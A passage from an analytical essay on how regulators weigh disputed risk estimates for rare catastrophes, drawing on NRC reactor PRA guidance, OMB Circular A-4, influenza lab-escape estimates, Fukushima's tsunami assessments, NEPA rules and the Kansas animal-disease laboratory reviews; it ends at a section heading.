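The organisers of the NRC's 1990 reactor risk study didn't score their experts. Instead, they adopted principles that included choosing experts with diverse opinions and using the best available techniques for eliciting probabilities (Hora and Iman, 1989). That may be about as much as anyone can do for a question as hard to test against experience as the fault.

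### Bounds without weights

If nothing supports the figure of 0.1 for model B, the assessors can leave it out and report only that the frequency lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. This is honest, but the limit falls inside that range, so the regulator still cannot tell whether it is met. Ranges also widen quickly when analysts combine them. If a calculation multiplies three numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, though the ends of that range assume that all three numbers are wrong in the same direction.

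Bounds on the weight itself are often more useful. Suppose the geologists can agree only that B's weight should be between 2% and 30%. The mean then lies between 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,300. That whole range is over the limit, so the regulator can decide without an exact weight.

### The NRC's seven stages

NUREG-1855, the guidance by Drouin and colleagues, uses bounds to address what a PRA omits and sensitivity analysis to address disputed models. It has seven stages, A to G, which analysts may repeat. At Stage A, the plant's owner and the NRC staff establish that the guidance applies to the decision. At Stage B, the owner checks whether the PRA covers everything the decision could affect.

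**Stage C** deals with omissions. The owner first checks whether the missing hazard can plainly be ignored, as an avalanche can in a desert. If not, the owner makes a bounding estimate, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fires in one room, this could mean assuming that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If the resulting risk is negligible, the PRA can leave the hazard out. Showing only that the plant meets its design rules doesn't justify leaving it out. If the risk isn't negligible, the owner may try a less pessimistic estimate, extend the PRA, or narrow the request. For example, an owner whose PRA doesn't cover fires can leave unchanged all the equipment that would limit fire damage. The bounding estimate's weakness is that it depends on what counts as "credible", which Drouin and colleagues define as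 what relevant experts can believe on a sound technical basis. If the experts wrongly dismiss a worse outcome, the bound will be too low.

In **Stage D**, which deals with doubtful numbers, the owner has to allow for one mistaken failure rate that may affect several components. Drouin and colleagues give an example with two valves of the same type, each with an average failure probability of 0.0015. Squaring this average gives a probability of 2.3 in a million that both fail. But the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same data, so if one is higher than expected, the other is too. Averaging the square over the range of possible values gives 6 in a million, 2.7 times as much. This increase is separate from common-cause failure, because it occurs even if the valves fail independently.

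Stage E deals with disputed models. The owner lists the disputed assumptions, drops those that don't affect the decision, and tests the rest. An assumption is "key" if a credible alternative could bring the result to or past the limit. The owner may also drop an assumption if it comes from a *consensus model*, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. There is no agreed list of consensus models. Exempting these models saves much work on matters that few engineers dispute, but it could also remove the most important disagreement. If nearly all geologists used model A, it might qualify as a consensus model, and nobody would have to calculate the result under model B.

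At Stage F, the owner responds to what the tests revealed. The options include better analysis, a narrower request, extra precautions, and monitoring. Drouin and colleagues warn that a precaution has to fit the accident. For example, posting someone to watch for fires helps with slow ones but is useless against a sudden high-energy electrical fault.

**Stage G** is the NRC's review. The staff's scrutiny depends on how close the result is to the limit:

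| Result compared with the limit | What the NRC staff do |
|---|---|
| At least about ten times lower | Check the monitoring plan and the relevant peer review findings; generally no audit |
| Lower, but within a factor of ten | Examine the peer review findings more closely; an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly above or below | Expect extra precautions and probably audit the PRA |
| Clearly above | Normally refuse, unless the change would reduce the plant's overall risk |

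NRC staff place a result in this table mainly by its mean, even if the mean is comfortably below the limit and the 95th percentile is near it. But the mean usually reflects only uncertain inputs within the chosen model. Drouin and colleagues write that weighting rival models is possible but not typical, and name earthquake hazard as one of the exceptions. So if two groups of experts disagree about a fault, a less favoured model that predicts a higher risk raises the mean, perhaps to 1 in 10,000. If they disagree just as strongly about how a core melts, the analyst would normally pick one model and use the other only as a sensitivity test, and the mean could be 1 in a million. The staff would still see the test result and ask for a justification, but the number they compare with the limit would be a hundred times lower. It is hard to see a reason for this difference other than habit.

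### Choosing a rule for the decision

The usual argument for the mean is that it counts each model in proportion to its weight. If the weights are sound, a regulator who judges hundreds of reactors by their means will see about as many accidents as expected. But the mean can depend almost entirely on the least trusted model. Giving 1% weight to a model that predicts a release every hundred years adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the mean, so anyone who persuades the assessors to do this can block approval.

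Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls this problem fanaticism and argues that a claim should lose credibility as it grows more extreme. On some reasonable assumptions, credibility falls fast enough that exaggerating a threat makes it count for less. This limits the influence of wild claims, but model B isn't one.

The mean also depends on how probable the extremes are, which is seldom clear from data. Phillips-Robins gives an example in which doubling carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of warming the Earth by more than 5°C. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about 6°C. If they have a "fat tail", meaning that extremes are much more common, the chance of more than 10°C exceeds 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions such a tail makes the expected loss infinite. Capping the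 loss at the value of human survival makes it finite, but the result then depends on the cap the analyst chooses.

A regulator could instead require the 95th percentile to meet the limit. This is often more cautious than testing the mean, but it can be laxer because the percentile is less sensitive to how bad the worst model is. In the table of weights, putting 4% on model B gives a 95th percentile of one in a million, which passes, while the mean is four times the limit. The percentile leaves out anything to which the assessors give less than 5% weight, and for catastrophes that may be most of the risk. Using both tests would require no extra calculation, since the same one supplies both figures.

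**Safety margins** can make the choice of model unimportant. If the owner strengthened the buildings until the frequency was 1 in 200,000 even under model B, the reactor would pass however the models were weighted. Margins sometimes also protect against failures that no model includes. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin stainless lining, which held. According to the NRC, engineers had underestimated such corrosion in several cases because of mistaken assumptions about the leaks.

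The stronger buildings cost more, and the assessors themselves think there is a 90% chance that the fault those buildings guard against can't move. Drouin and colleagues add that pessimistic assumptions in one part of a probabilistic risk assessment can hide the importance of another part. For example, an owner who overstates the earthquake risk may neglect the pumps.

**Staged approval** means permitting a little, watching the results, and then permitting more. It works if the first stage soon produces evidence or does little harm when it goes wrong. Drouin and colleagues describe a good example, in which an owner wants to relax the special requirements on minor equipment. The owner assumes that the failure rate will rise by some factor, shows that the risk would still be small, and then counts failures, which are frequent enough to test the assumption.

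The regulator would learn almost nothing from simply running the reactor near the fault. After 40 years without a release, the weight on model B should fall only from 10% to about 9.6%, and the mean would take about 2,500 years to fall below the limit. Refusing the second stage is also politically harder once somebody has paid for the first.

**Buying information** is more promising here, since geologists can dig a trench across a fault and look for signs of past movement. To calculate its value, suppose that running the reactor for 40 years is worth $1 billion more than the best alternative, and that a release would cost $100 billion. The expected cost of releases is then about $4 million under model A and $4 billion under model B, or $404 million on average. A regulator who cared only about expected costs would approve the reactor even though it is ten times over the limit. But if a trench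 could reveal for certain which model was right, the regulator would refuse the reactor whenever B was true. That gives a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a net loss of $3 billion, so the trench is worth up to $300 million.

Real evidence is rarely so decisive, and it can take years to gather. After PEGASOS, the Swiss plant owners paid for more data and newer models of ground shaking to reduce the uncertainty (Renault, *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*). The experts began that work in 2008, four years after the first study ended, and the Swiss regulator published its review in 2016 (ENSI, 2016). American regulators have moved slowly too. NRC staff opened an inquiry in 2005 into higher earthquake estimates for central and eastern plants (NRC, *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*). In March 2012, a year after Fukushima,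 the agency asked every American plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard. The reactors kept running in the meantime, so regulators who wait for more information are also deciding what to permit until it arrives.

**Precaution** would mean refusing the reactor because nobody can rule out model B. Under the strict version, often called maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Its defenders argue that some uncertainty is too deep to express as probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think this is true of catastrophic risks in general. If they are right, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have no basis, so the mean calculated from them is of no use.

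Phillips-Robins rejects this, arguing that strict precaution would ban a drug that saves thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term harm. It also gives no answer when either choice could lead to catastrophe, as with research on dangerous viruses, which might prevent a pandemic or start one. Restricting the rule to plausible threats still requires probabilities, because somebody has to decide how plausible a threat must be. He also thinks that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, because policymakers have to choose and each choice implies a judgment about the odds.

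The objections to strict precaution are convincing, but the last argument goes too far. A regulator who refuses the reactor for exceeding the limit acts as though model B's probability is above about 0.9%. She doesn't commit to 10% or any other figure, and she could reasonably say she has none. Choices imply that a probability is above or below some threshold, and that is often enough to make a decision. In the fault example, precaution and the mean both lead to refusal, and they would differ only if B were very unlikely.

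### What Circular A-4 requires

Circular A-4, first issued by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2003, sets out how federal agencies should analyze the costs and benefits of new regulations. Agencies should report expected values and generally assume that society is neutral about risk, so that only the expected loss counts. Rules with an annual economic effect of $1 billion or more need a formal analysis of uncertainty. Agencies may also consider postponing a decision until they have better data, if they count the cost of delay.

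The 2003 Circular has no separate treatment of catastrophic risk. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to add one. Agencies would still begin with a quantified cost-benefit analysis but would have to consider fat tails. If the result relied on very small probabilities of enormous harm, they would also have to make a convincing case in words. He noted that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of reducing the risk of pandemics.

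OMB replaced the Circular in November 2023, with changes that affected catastrophic risks indirectly. The new version gave agencies more guidance on accounting for society's risk aversion and lowered the standard discount rate, which determines how much future harm counts today, to 2% a year. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $138 million at 2%, $52 million at 3% and just over $1 million at 7%, so the old rates make it harder to justify spending on distant catastrophes.

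According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, so agencies writing rules are back to expected values and risk neutrality. In the fault example, that means using the mean. The Circular covers only rulemaking, so it doesn't govern a decision to license one reactor or to fund one experiment on a dangerous virus.

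## What should an agency disclose about studies that disagree with its own?

An assessor can largely determine a result by choosing which published values to use before calculating anything. Suppose the assessor of the invented virus laboratory needs the yearly chance that a worker catches the virus and the chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak. If the published values for each differ by a factor of 100, the lowest pair gives an outbreak risk 10,000 times smaller than the highest pair. Both pairs come from respectable papers, so a reviewer who checked every citation would find nothing wrong. Weights and sensitivity tests don't help either, because they cover only the values the assessor mentions.

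### What good disclosure contains

The assessor should describe how she searched for studies, list those that conflict, state her rule for choosing among them, and give the result under the values she rejected. For the invented laboratory, this could take a paragraph on the search and one small table. Her rule was to prefer complete records from laboratories with similar equipment, and she assumed that one infection in 100 starts an outbreak.

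| Study | Chance of an infection per year | Why she used or rejected it | Chance of an outbreak per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | Used: similar equipment, complete records | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 1 in 20 | Rejected: older equipment | 1 in 2,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | Rejected: missed mild infections | 1 in 100,000 |

The regulator can see from the last column whether the choice matters. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the laboratory passes under all three studies. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, it fails under study B, and the regulator should find out whether the equipment really differs.

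The assessor should write the rule before she sees the results and apply it to every study. If she rejects study B for its old equipment, she has to check the equipment in study C too. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) points out that many regulators already have conventions for ranking evidence and choosing models, which leave analysts less discretion. He adds that such conventions cause trouble when nobody states the assumptions behind them.

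### How likely is an influenza escape?

In 2012 two research teams, one led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A year later, 22 virologists announced their interest in similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. They hoped to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics feared that an infected laboratory worker would start one.

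In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) put the chance of a pandemic from a lab escape as high as 27% if ten laboratories worked with potential pandemic pathogens for ten years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published their own estimate later that year, and Fouchier answered them in 2015 with a calculation for his laboratory in Rotterdam.

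| Input | Klotz and Sylvester | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year; 2.4% in the worst case | 0.2% per laboratory-year, or 1% per full-time worker-year | Far lower, because of his laboratory's extra protections and the lack of recorded virus infections |
| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 1% to 30% | 5% to 60% | Lower, because of vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine |
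| Result | Up to 27% for ten laboratories over ten years | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year | Less than once in 33 billion years |

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that a laboratory would cause an average of one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. Fouchier's estimate implies an average wait of more than twice the age of the universe, a rate at least three million times lower.

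Both teams of critics took their figure of 0.2% from the same report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The report covered the years 2004 to 2010 at American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous microbes. Klotz and Sylvester counted four infections that nobody had noticed or reported at the time, and divided them by 2,044 laboratory-years. They call the result an underestimate because the 2,044 includes laboratories at safety levels other than the one where the infections happened. They had requested a breakdown from the CDC but had not received it.

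But Klotz and Sylvester could have counted all the laboratory infections in the CDC data, including those that were noticed. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a total of 11 in the same data, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Klotz and Sylvester had a reason to count only the unnoticed infections, since doctors can isolate a worker who is known to be infected, but that worker can infect others before anyone notices.

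Their worst case came from another source, the Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of its planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment gave about a 70% chance over 50 years that escaped foot-and-mouth virus would cause an infection, or 2.4% a year. Foot-and-mouth disease affects livestock and can leave a building by routes other than an infected worker, so this is a poor stand-in for the rate at which virologists catch influenza. The department later cut its estimate to 0.11% over 50 years. Klotz and Sylvester rejected the lower number because independent reviewers had called it overly optimistic. They disclosed it and explained their choice, but didn't show what it would do to their result:

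| Source of the infection or escape rate | Rate per laboratory-year | Chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Second Kansas estimate | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Four unnoticed infections | 0.2% | 18% |
| All 11 infections | 0.5% | 42% |
| First Kansas estimate | 2.4% | 91% |

The worst case also contains a mistake that understates the risk. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied the 91% chance of at least one escape by the 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, which gives 27%. But at 2.4% a year, a hundred laboratory-years would produce 2.4 escapes on average, and each could start a pandemic. Their inputs give 1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.3)¹⁰⁰, or about 51%. With the low values of both inputs, 0.2% and 1%, the same formula gives 0.2%. A reader who sees only "as high as 27%" doesn't learn that the estimates range from 0.2% to about 51%.

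Fouchier was right that none of the infections in the CDC data involved a virus, but this supports his case less than it seems to. By the rule of three, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, and many of those laboratories didn't work with viruses. Most of his reduction therefore had to come from the protections in his own laboratory, and there was little data on how well they work together. The correction for flawed arguments is also large. If his argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applies in that case, the risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, some 3,000 times his estimate.

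The chance that one infection starts a pandemic depends mostly on how contagious the virus is, which nobody can know before making it. Merler and colleagues simulated an escape in the Netherlands, tracking individual workers, households and schools. Without a response, the chance of a large outbreak was about 25% if each infected person infected 1.1 others and over 80% if each infected more than two. With prompt tracing, quarantine and school closures, it stayed below 10% as long as each person infected fewer than 1.5 others. With a more contagious virus, 5% to 15% of simulated escapes went unnoticed. Both sides could find support in this study, depending on the contagiousness and response they assume.

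In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Gryphon concluded that there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate absolute probabilities reliably, and mainly compared the risk from modified viruses with the risk from unmodified ones. This comparison doesn't depend on the disputed rate of laboratory infections, provided that people handle both viruses with the same precautions. If a modification makes an infection five times as likely to start a pandemic, the modified virus is five times as risky whether workers get infected once in 500 years or once in a million years.

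This was a sensible way to find out which experiments add the most risk. It couldn't settle whether to permit them, because a fivefold increase is alarming if the original risk is 1 in 10,000 a year but not if it is 1 in 33 billion. The ratio also leaves out Fouchier's main point, that his laboratory took precautions others didn't.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

In July 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the country's Pacific coast. The body concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896, whose tsunami killed about 22,000 people, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. It put the chance over the next 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. There was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the body later graded its confidence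 in the location and probability as C on a scale from A to D.

Earlier that year, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a tsunami assessment method for nuclear plants that assumed no earthquake of this type off Fukushima. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, used that method and estimated a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of the government's scenario, but dropped the request after the company objected.

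TEPCO finally did a trial calculation in 2008, while checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines. It assumed an earthquake like the one in 1896, but off Fukushima, and got a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Managers discussed a seawall, then decided to keep using the older method while the engineers' society studied the question at their request. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

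Choosing between the two views of the trench is like choosing between models A and B in the invented fault dispute. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. If such a tsunami was certain to damage a core, giving the government's evaluation a weight of only 5% would be enough to bring the mean chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year, the NRC's guideline. That guideline didn't apply in Japan, but a grade of C hardly justifies a weight below 5%.

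Japanese courts have been more forgiving. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the evaluation and a seawall designed for the predicted wave would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight buildings. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. Lower courts had doubted that the evaluation was reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant.

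Those rulings concern whether anyone had to build a wall or stop the reactors, which is much more demanding than disclosure. TEPCO could have sent the regulator both tsunami heights in 2008, with its reasons for preferring the lower one, at almost no cost. The regulator might still have done nothing, but it would have had nearly three years to ask for cheaper protections, such as emergency generators on higher ground.

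TEPCO's reluctance was not unusual. According to the National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment*, NASA abandoned numerical risk estimates in the Apollo era partly because the first ones were so high that publishing them would have threatened the space programme's political future.

### What American environmental law required

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978 until 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, part of the president's office, had regulations for these studies. They required an agency's final impact statement to discuss and respond to any "responsible opposing view" that its draft had not adequately covered.

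Another provision, on missing information, required agencies in its 1978 version to include a "worst case analysis" when they lacked important facts. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced this with four disclosures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). An agency had to state that information was incomplete or unavailable, explain its relevance, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. The duty covered catastrophic effects of low probability as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was "not based on pure conjecture".

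The 1986 wording was probably an improvement, because people can always imagine a worse case. It would have covered something like the Japanese evaluation, which came from a government body and had a stated probability. Its weakness was that it applied only if the agency recognised that information was missing. An agency that considered its own study good enough could omit the disclosures and wait for a commenter to raise a conflicting study.

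FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* shows that nearly the same wording was still in force in January 2025. That month President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue its regulations. In February the Council published an interim rule removing them, saying it might lack authority to bind other agencies without that order. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January. The Council had received about 108,000 comments, counted 457 of them as unique, and made no changes in response.

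NEPA still requires agencies to use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their documents, but the specific duties now depend on each agency's procedures. Many of those procedures were decades old, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. By mid-2025 many departments had rewritten or withdrawn theirs, including the Department of Energy, which owns the Brookhaven collider, and the Department of Agriculture, which runs the Kansas laboratory. So whether an agency must report a disputed estimate of a rare catastrophe may now vary between departments. Supporters of the change told the Council that agencies know their own programmes best and shouldn't have to follow one set of rules for everything.

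Courts have also become less likely to overrule agencies. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court sided with a regulator that had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining that a planned railway in Utah might cause. The Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail, provided that their choices are reasonable. It wanted to stop lawsuits from making impact statements longer and slower to produce. An opponent can still sue an agency for ignoring a conflicting study, but has to show that leaving it out was unreasonable, which is harder when the study is about a one-in-a-million event than when it is about a likely effect.

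### The 2006 attempt at a common standard

The White House once tried to require this kind of disclosure across the government. The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) would have set "uniform, minimum standards" for federal risk assessments. It would have required agencies to weight studies by quality and test reasonable alternatives to critical assumptions. For influential assessments, agencies would also have had to compare their results with those of other qualified organisations, show how the choice of study affected the results, and explain why they preferred their position to those of commenters. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2006), which represents small businesses within the government, supported the plan, partly because it would help agencies compare risks when there are competing studies.

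OMB asked the National Academies to review the draft, and their committee objected to nearly all of these requirements:

- There is no standard procedure for weighting studies, so numerical weights would add another layer of judgement and uncertainty.
- Other organisations may not follow the agency's standards, so comparing results with theirs could make the agency's work worse.
- Showing results for several health effects can mislead. For methylmercury, a form of mercury that accumulates in fish, the committee thought an assessment should use the most sensitive effect, not a milder alternative.
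- Testing every "reasonable" alternative assumption could lead to "endless guesswork", because the draft didn't define which assumptions it meant.
- Answering every commenter would take time away from other assessments.

The committee also asked whether the draft bulletin's vague wording might let agencies hold studies with unwelcome results to a higher standard. It concluded that the bulletin was "fundamentally flawed" and that each agency should write its own technical guidance. OMB withdrew the bulletin in September 2007 and issued a memorandum restating general principles from 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB and Risk Assessment*.

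The committee was right about numerical weights, and probably right that one detailed rulebook can't serve both toxicologists and bridge engineers. Its objections to showing other results are weaker. An agency that chooses among studies by using the most sensitive effect can state that rule, list the studies it excludes, and still base its decision on the result the rule selects. The cost of disclosure is a fair concern for the hundreds of routine assessments that agencies produce, but a few more pages of rejected values would add very little to the cost of assessing a reactor or a high-containment laboratory.

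### The order on "gold standard science"

President Trump's May 2025 order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* directs agencies to acknowledge and document uncertainty, publish the data and models behind influential findings, and judge studies by the weight of the evidence. An agency that followed the order would disclose most of what is in the table for the invented laboratory.

The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios unless a law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. One of its examples is the fisheries service's use of worst-case assumptions about right whales to restrict lobster fishing in Maine. A federal appeals court had rejected that practice in 2023, holding that the service had to estimate what was likely rather than give the whales the benefit of the doubt.

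This instruction is hard to apply to rare catastrophes because nearly every scenario in a reactor's PRA is highly unlikely. An official could dismiss the government's tsunami scenario for Fukushima as overly precautionary. The exception for pertinent scenarios should prevent this, and agencies can still report a scenario that they may not rely on. But senior officials chosen by each agency's head handle violations of the order, and critics fear that they will enforce it selectively. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing the result under the disputed scenario even when it bases its decision on another.

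### Should values decide which study to use?

The fisheries service was following a view that many philosophers defend. Evidence rarely settles a scientific question completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner in the 1950s, and more recently Heather Douglas and Daniel Steel, argued that this decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. This is called the argument from inductive risk. An influenza assessor who accepted it might choose the higher infection rate, because wrongly dismissing a pandemic is much worse than wrongly delaying an experiment.

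The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability, rather than accept or reject a hypothesis, and let someone else decide what to do about it. Douglas answers that an assessor must make many choices before she has a probability to report, such as whether to count four infections or 11.

MacGillivray sides with Jeffrey. He accepts that values should determine which risks to study and what to do about them, but wants assessors to choose data and models only by how well they correspond to reality. Where several choices are plausible, they can run a sensitivity analysis. He also doubts that scientists have any authority to impose their own view of which mistakes are worse. How much harm a mistake does depends on what people do with the estimate. Exaggerating a flood risk does little harm if a town only improves its evacuation plan, but a lot if the town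 relocates everybody. One assessment may serve both decisions, so an assessor can't build in the right amount of caution for each.

Caution also accumulates when several assessors each choose a high value to be safe without saying so, and the regulator may add a safety margin without knowing that the estimate already contains one. An assessor who thinks the research is valuable can just as easily choose low values, and a reader would have trouble detecting either bias.

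MacGillivray's position has a practical limit, which he partly concedes. An assessment with ten disputed inputs and three plausible values for each has 59,049 possible results, and no regulator will read them all. Someone has to decide which alternatives to calculate and show, and the harm a mistake would cause is a good guide. TEPCO should have calculated the larger tsunami in 2002 because ignoring it would be disastrous if the government's evaluation was right. Calculating an alternative doesn't require inflating its probability. A regulator who wants more caution can set a stricter limit or require the 95th percentile of the estimated risk to meet the limit, and everyone can see how much caution she has added.

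## What did outside review find in the Kansas animal-disease laboratory assessments?

Klotz and Sylvester had to choose between two estimates for an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Both came from the US Department of Homeland Security, within two years of each other, and covered the same building on the same site. The outside experts who reviewed the estimates did not accept either one.

The department planned the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Scientists there study foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly infectious among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and the law bars the live virus from the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits it. In January 2009 the department chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, within 200 miles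 of about a tenth of the country's cattle.

### Holding back the money

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department's analysis of what would happen if the virus escaped. Congress then ordered a risk assessment for the site and barred the department from committing construction money until the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, had reviewed it. When the 2010 review found serious faults, Congress withheld the money again and ordered a revised assessment and a second review.

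Neither law required the reviewers to be satisfied, so they could delay the laboratory but couldn't stop it. The first spending ban ended once they had finished. The second law, as quoted in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), released the money once the department had completed half of the design and submitted a revised assessment. The reviewers, however, describe that ban as lasting until their own work was done.

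### Where the 70% came from

The department's 2010 assessment concluded that the laboratory posed an "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the disease arriving from elsewhere, which it didn't estimate. It also gave separate figures for the ways the virus might escape but didn't combine them over the building's expected 50-year life.

The reviewers combined the department's figures. According to *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the closing chapter of the National Research Council's 2010 review, those figures implied a nearly 70% chance that an escape would infect animals outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The risk came from workers, who might carry the virus out on contaminated objects, or in their airways if they had not worn masks. Combining the figures required no new data and was probably the most useful thing either review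 did.

The reviewers thought that the real risk could be significantly higher still, because no scenario covered the daily washing of animal pens, which is normal in such laboratories and throws virus into the air. The assessors also ignored the university's veterinary clinics next door, which treat large numbers of sick animals. To estimate the size of an outbreak, they assumed that the authorities could find and cull 120 to 720 herds a day, which the reviewers didn't believe.

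### From 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000

The second assessment, delivered in February 2012, put the chance at 0.11% over 50 years. To compare the two, it helps to convert them to yearly rates. If *p* is the chance in any one year, then for the first assessment

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.70

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.30^(1/50), the 2.4% a year (1 in 42) that Klotz and Sylvester used. The same calculation turns 0.11% into about 1 in 46,000 a year. The yearly rates differ by a factor of about 1,100. Dividing 70% by 0.11% gives only about 640, because a 50-year probability can't rise above 100% however high the yearly rate is.

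The estimated risk from everyday accidents fell much more than the overall risk. The 70% came entirely from two everyday routes, whereas the 0.11% covered 142 possible events, including tornadoes and earthquakes. The assessors now rated natural hazards about 20 times as likely as everyday operations to release the virus. That puts the risk from everyday operations at roughly 1 in a million a year, some 23,000 times lower than before.

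Sources differ on what the 0.11% measures. In the reviewers' summary, it is the chance of a release, but in the announcement of their findings in Infection Control Today, it is the chance of a release that leads to an infection. The two assessments are comparable under the second reading. Under the first, the chance of an infection would be below 0.11% and the gap between the assessments would be wider.

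Part of the drop may have been real. By 2012 the architects had finished 65% of the design, and the assessors could count protections that weren't in the 2010 plans. They also assumed a new rule requiring masks for everyone working with infected animals. But workers without masks had accounted for only about half of the original risk, so removing that route completely would have cut the yearly rate from 2.4% to about 1.2%.

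### What pushed the estimate down

The 2012 reviewers mostly approved of the methods. The assessors had drawn event trees and put numbers on them, as a probabilistic risk assessment should, but the reviewers found problems with the inputs.

The assessments treated every failure as independent, which is the same mistake as assuming that two pumps never fail from a common cause. A worker in a hurry, for instance, may both skip the shower and wear a loose mask. The National Research Council warned that this error could make the total risk estimate far too low and put the risks in the wrong order. An everyday escape usually requires several safeguards to fail one after another, so assuming independence makes it look much rarer. A tornado can breach all of them at once, which may be part of why natural hazards ranked highest.

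The assessors assumed very low error rates for staff, and the reviewers could find no basis for them in published research or experience. For at least one route, the assessors expected workers in Kansas to make mistakes several times less often than people with similar skills in similar laboratories. They also assumed that masks would fail 2.5% of the time, a tenth of a published rate, because the laboratory would require a good fit. The reviewers criticized the assessors for citing only one study of mask failure, but they gave the published failure rate as about 25% in one passage and about 75% in another. The assumed rate was therefore either ten or thirty times lower than the published one, depending on which figure is correct.

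Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere had considered masks and decided that they were unnecessary. Experiments after Britain's 2001 epidemic found that, for a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from carrying the virus to other animals. The assessors cited two papers on these experiments but used experiments reported in 1969 and 1970 to calculate the risk. If the newer results hold for other strains, the 2010 assessment overstated the risk from this route, and the yearly rate behind its 70% estimate should have been lower, by up to about half.

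Other choices between conflicting studies went the opposite way. To estimate how much virus infected animals release into the air, the assessors relied on two studies and passed over at least four that had found much higher concentrations. For spills, they assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. They used only measurements made with one type of calf cell because a 1966 paper had found it the most sensitive, although laboratories had since switched to other cells. The National Research Council said the figure was at least 100 times too low for the most common daily procedure, growing the virus in cell cultures. But the Council gave typical concentrations for that procedure of 100,000 to 10 million units per millilitre, which would make the figure between about 3 and nearly 300 times too low.

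In other places the assessors took the lowest available value without explaining why. If they had stated a rule for choosing studies, as good disclosure requires, the reviewers could have seen whether there was a reason.

### Small biases, multiplied

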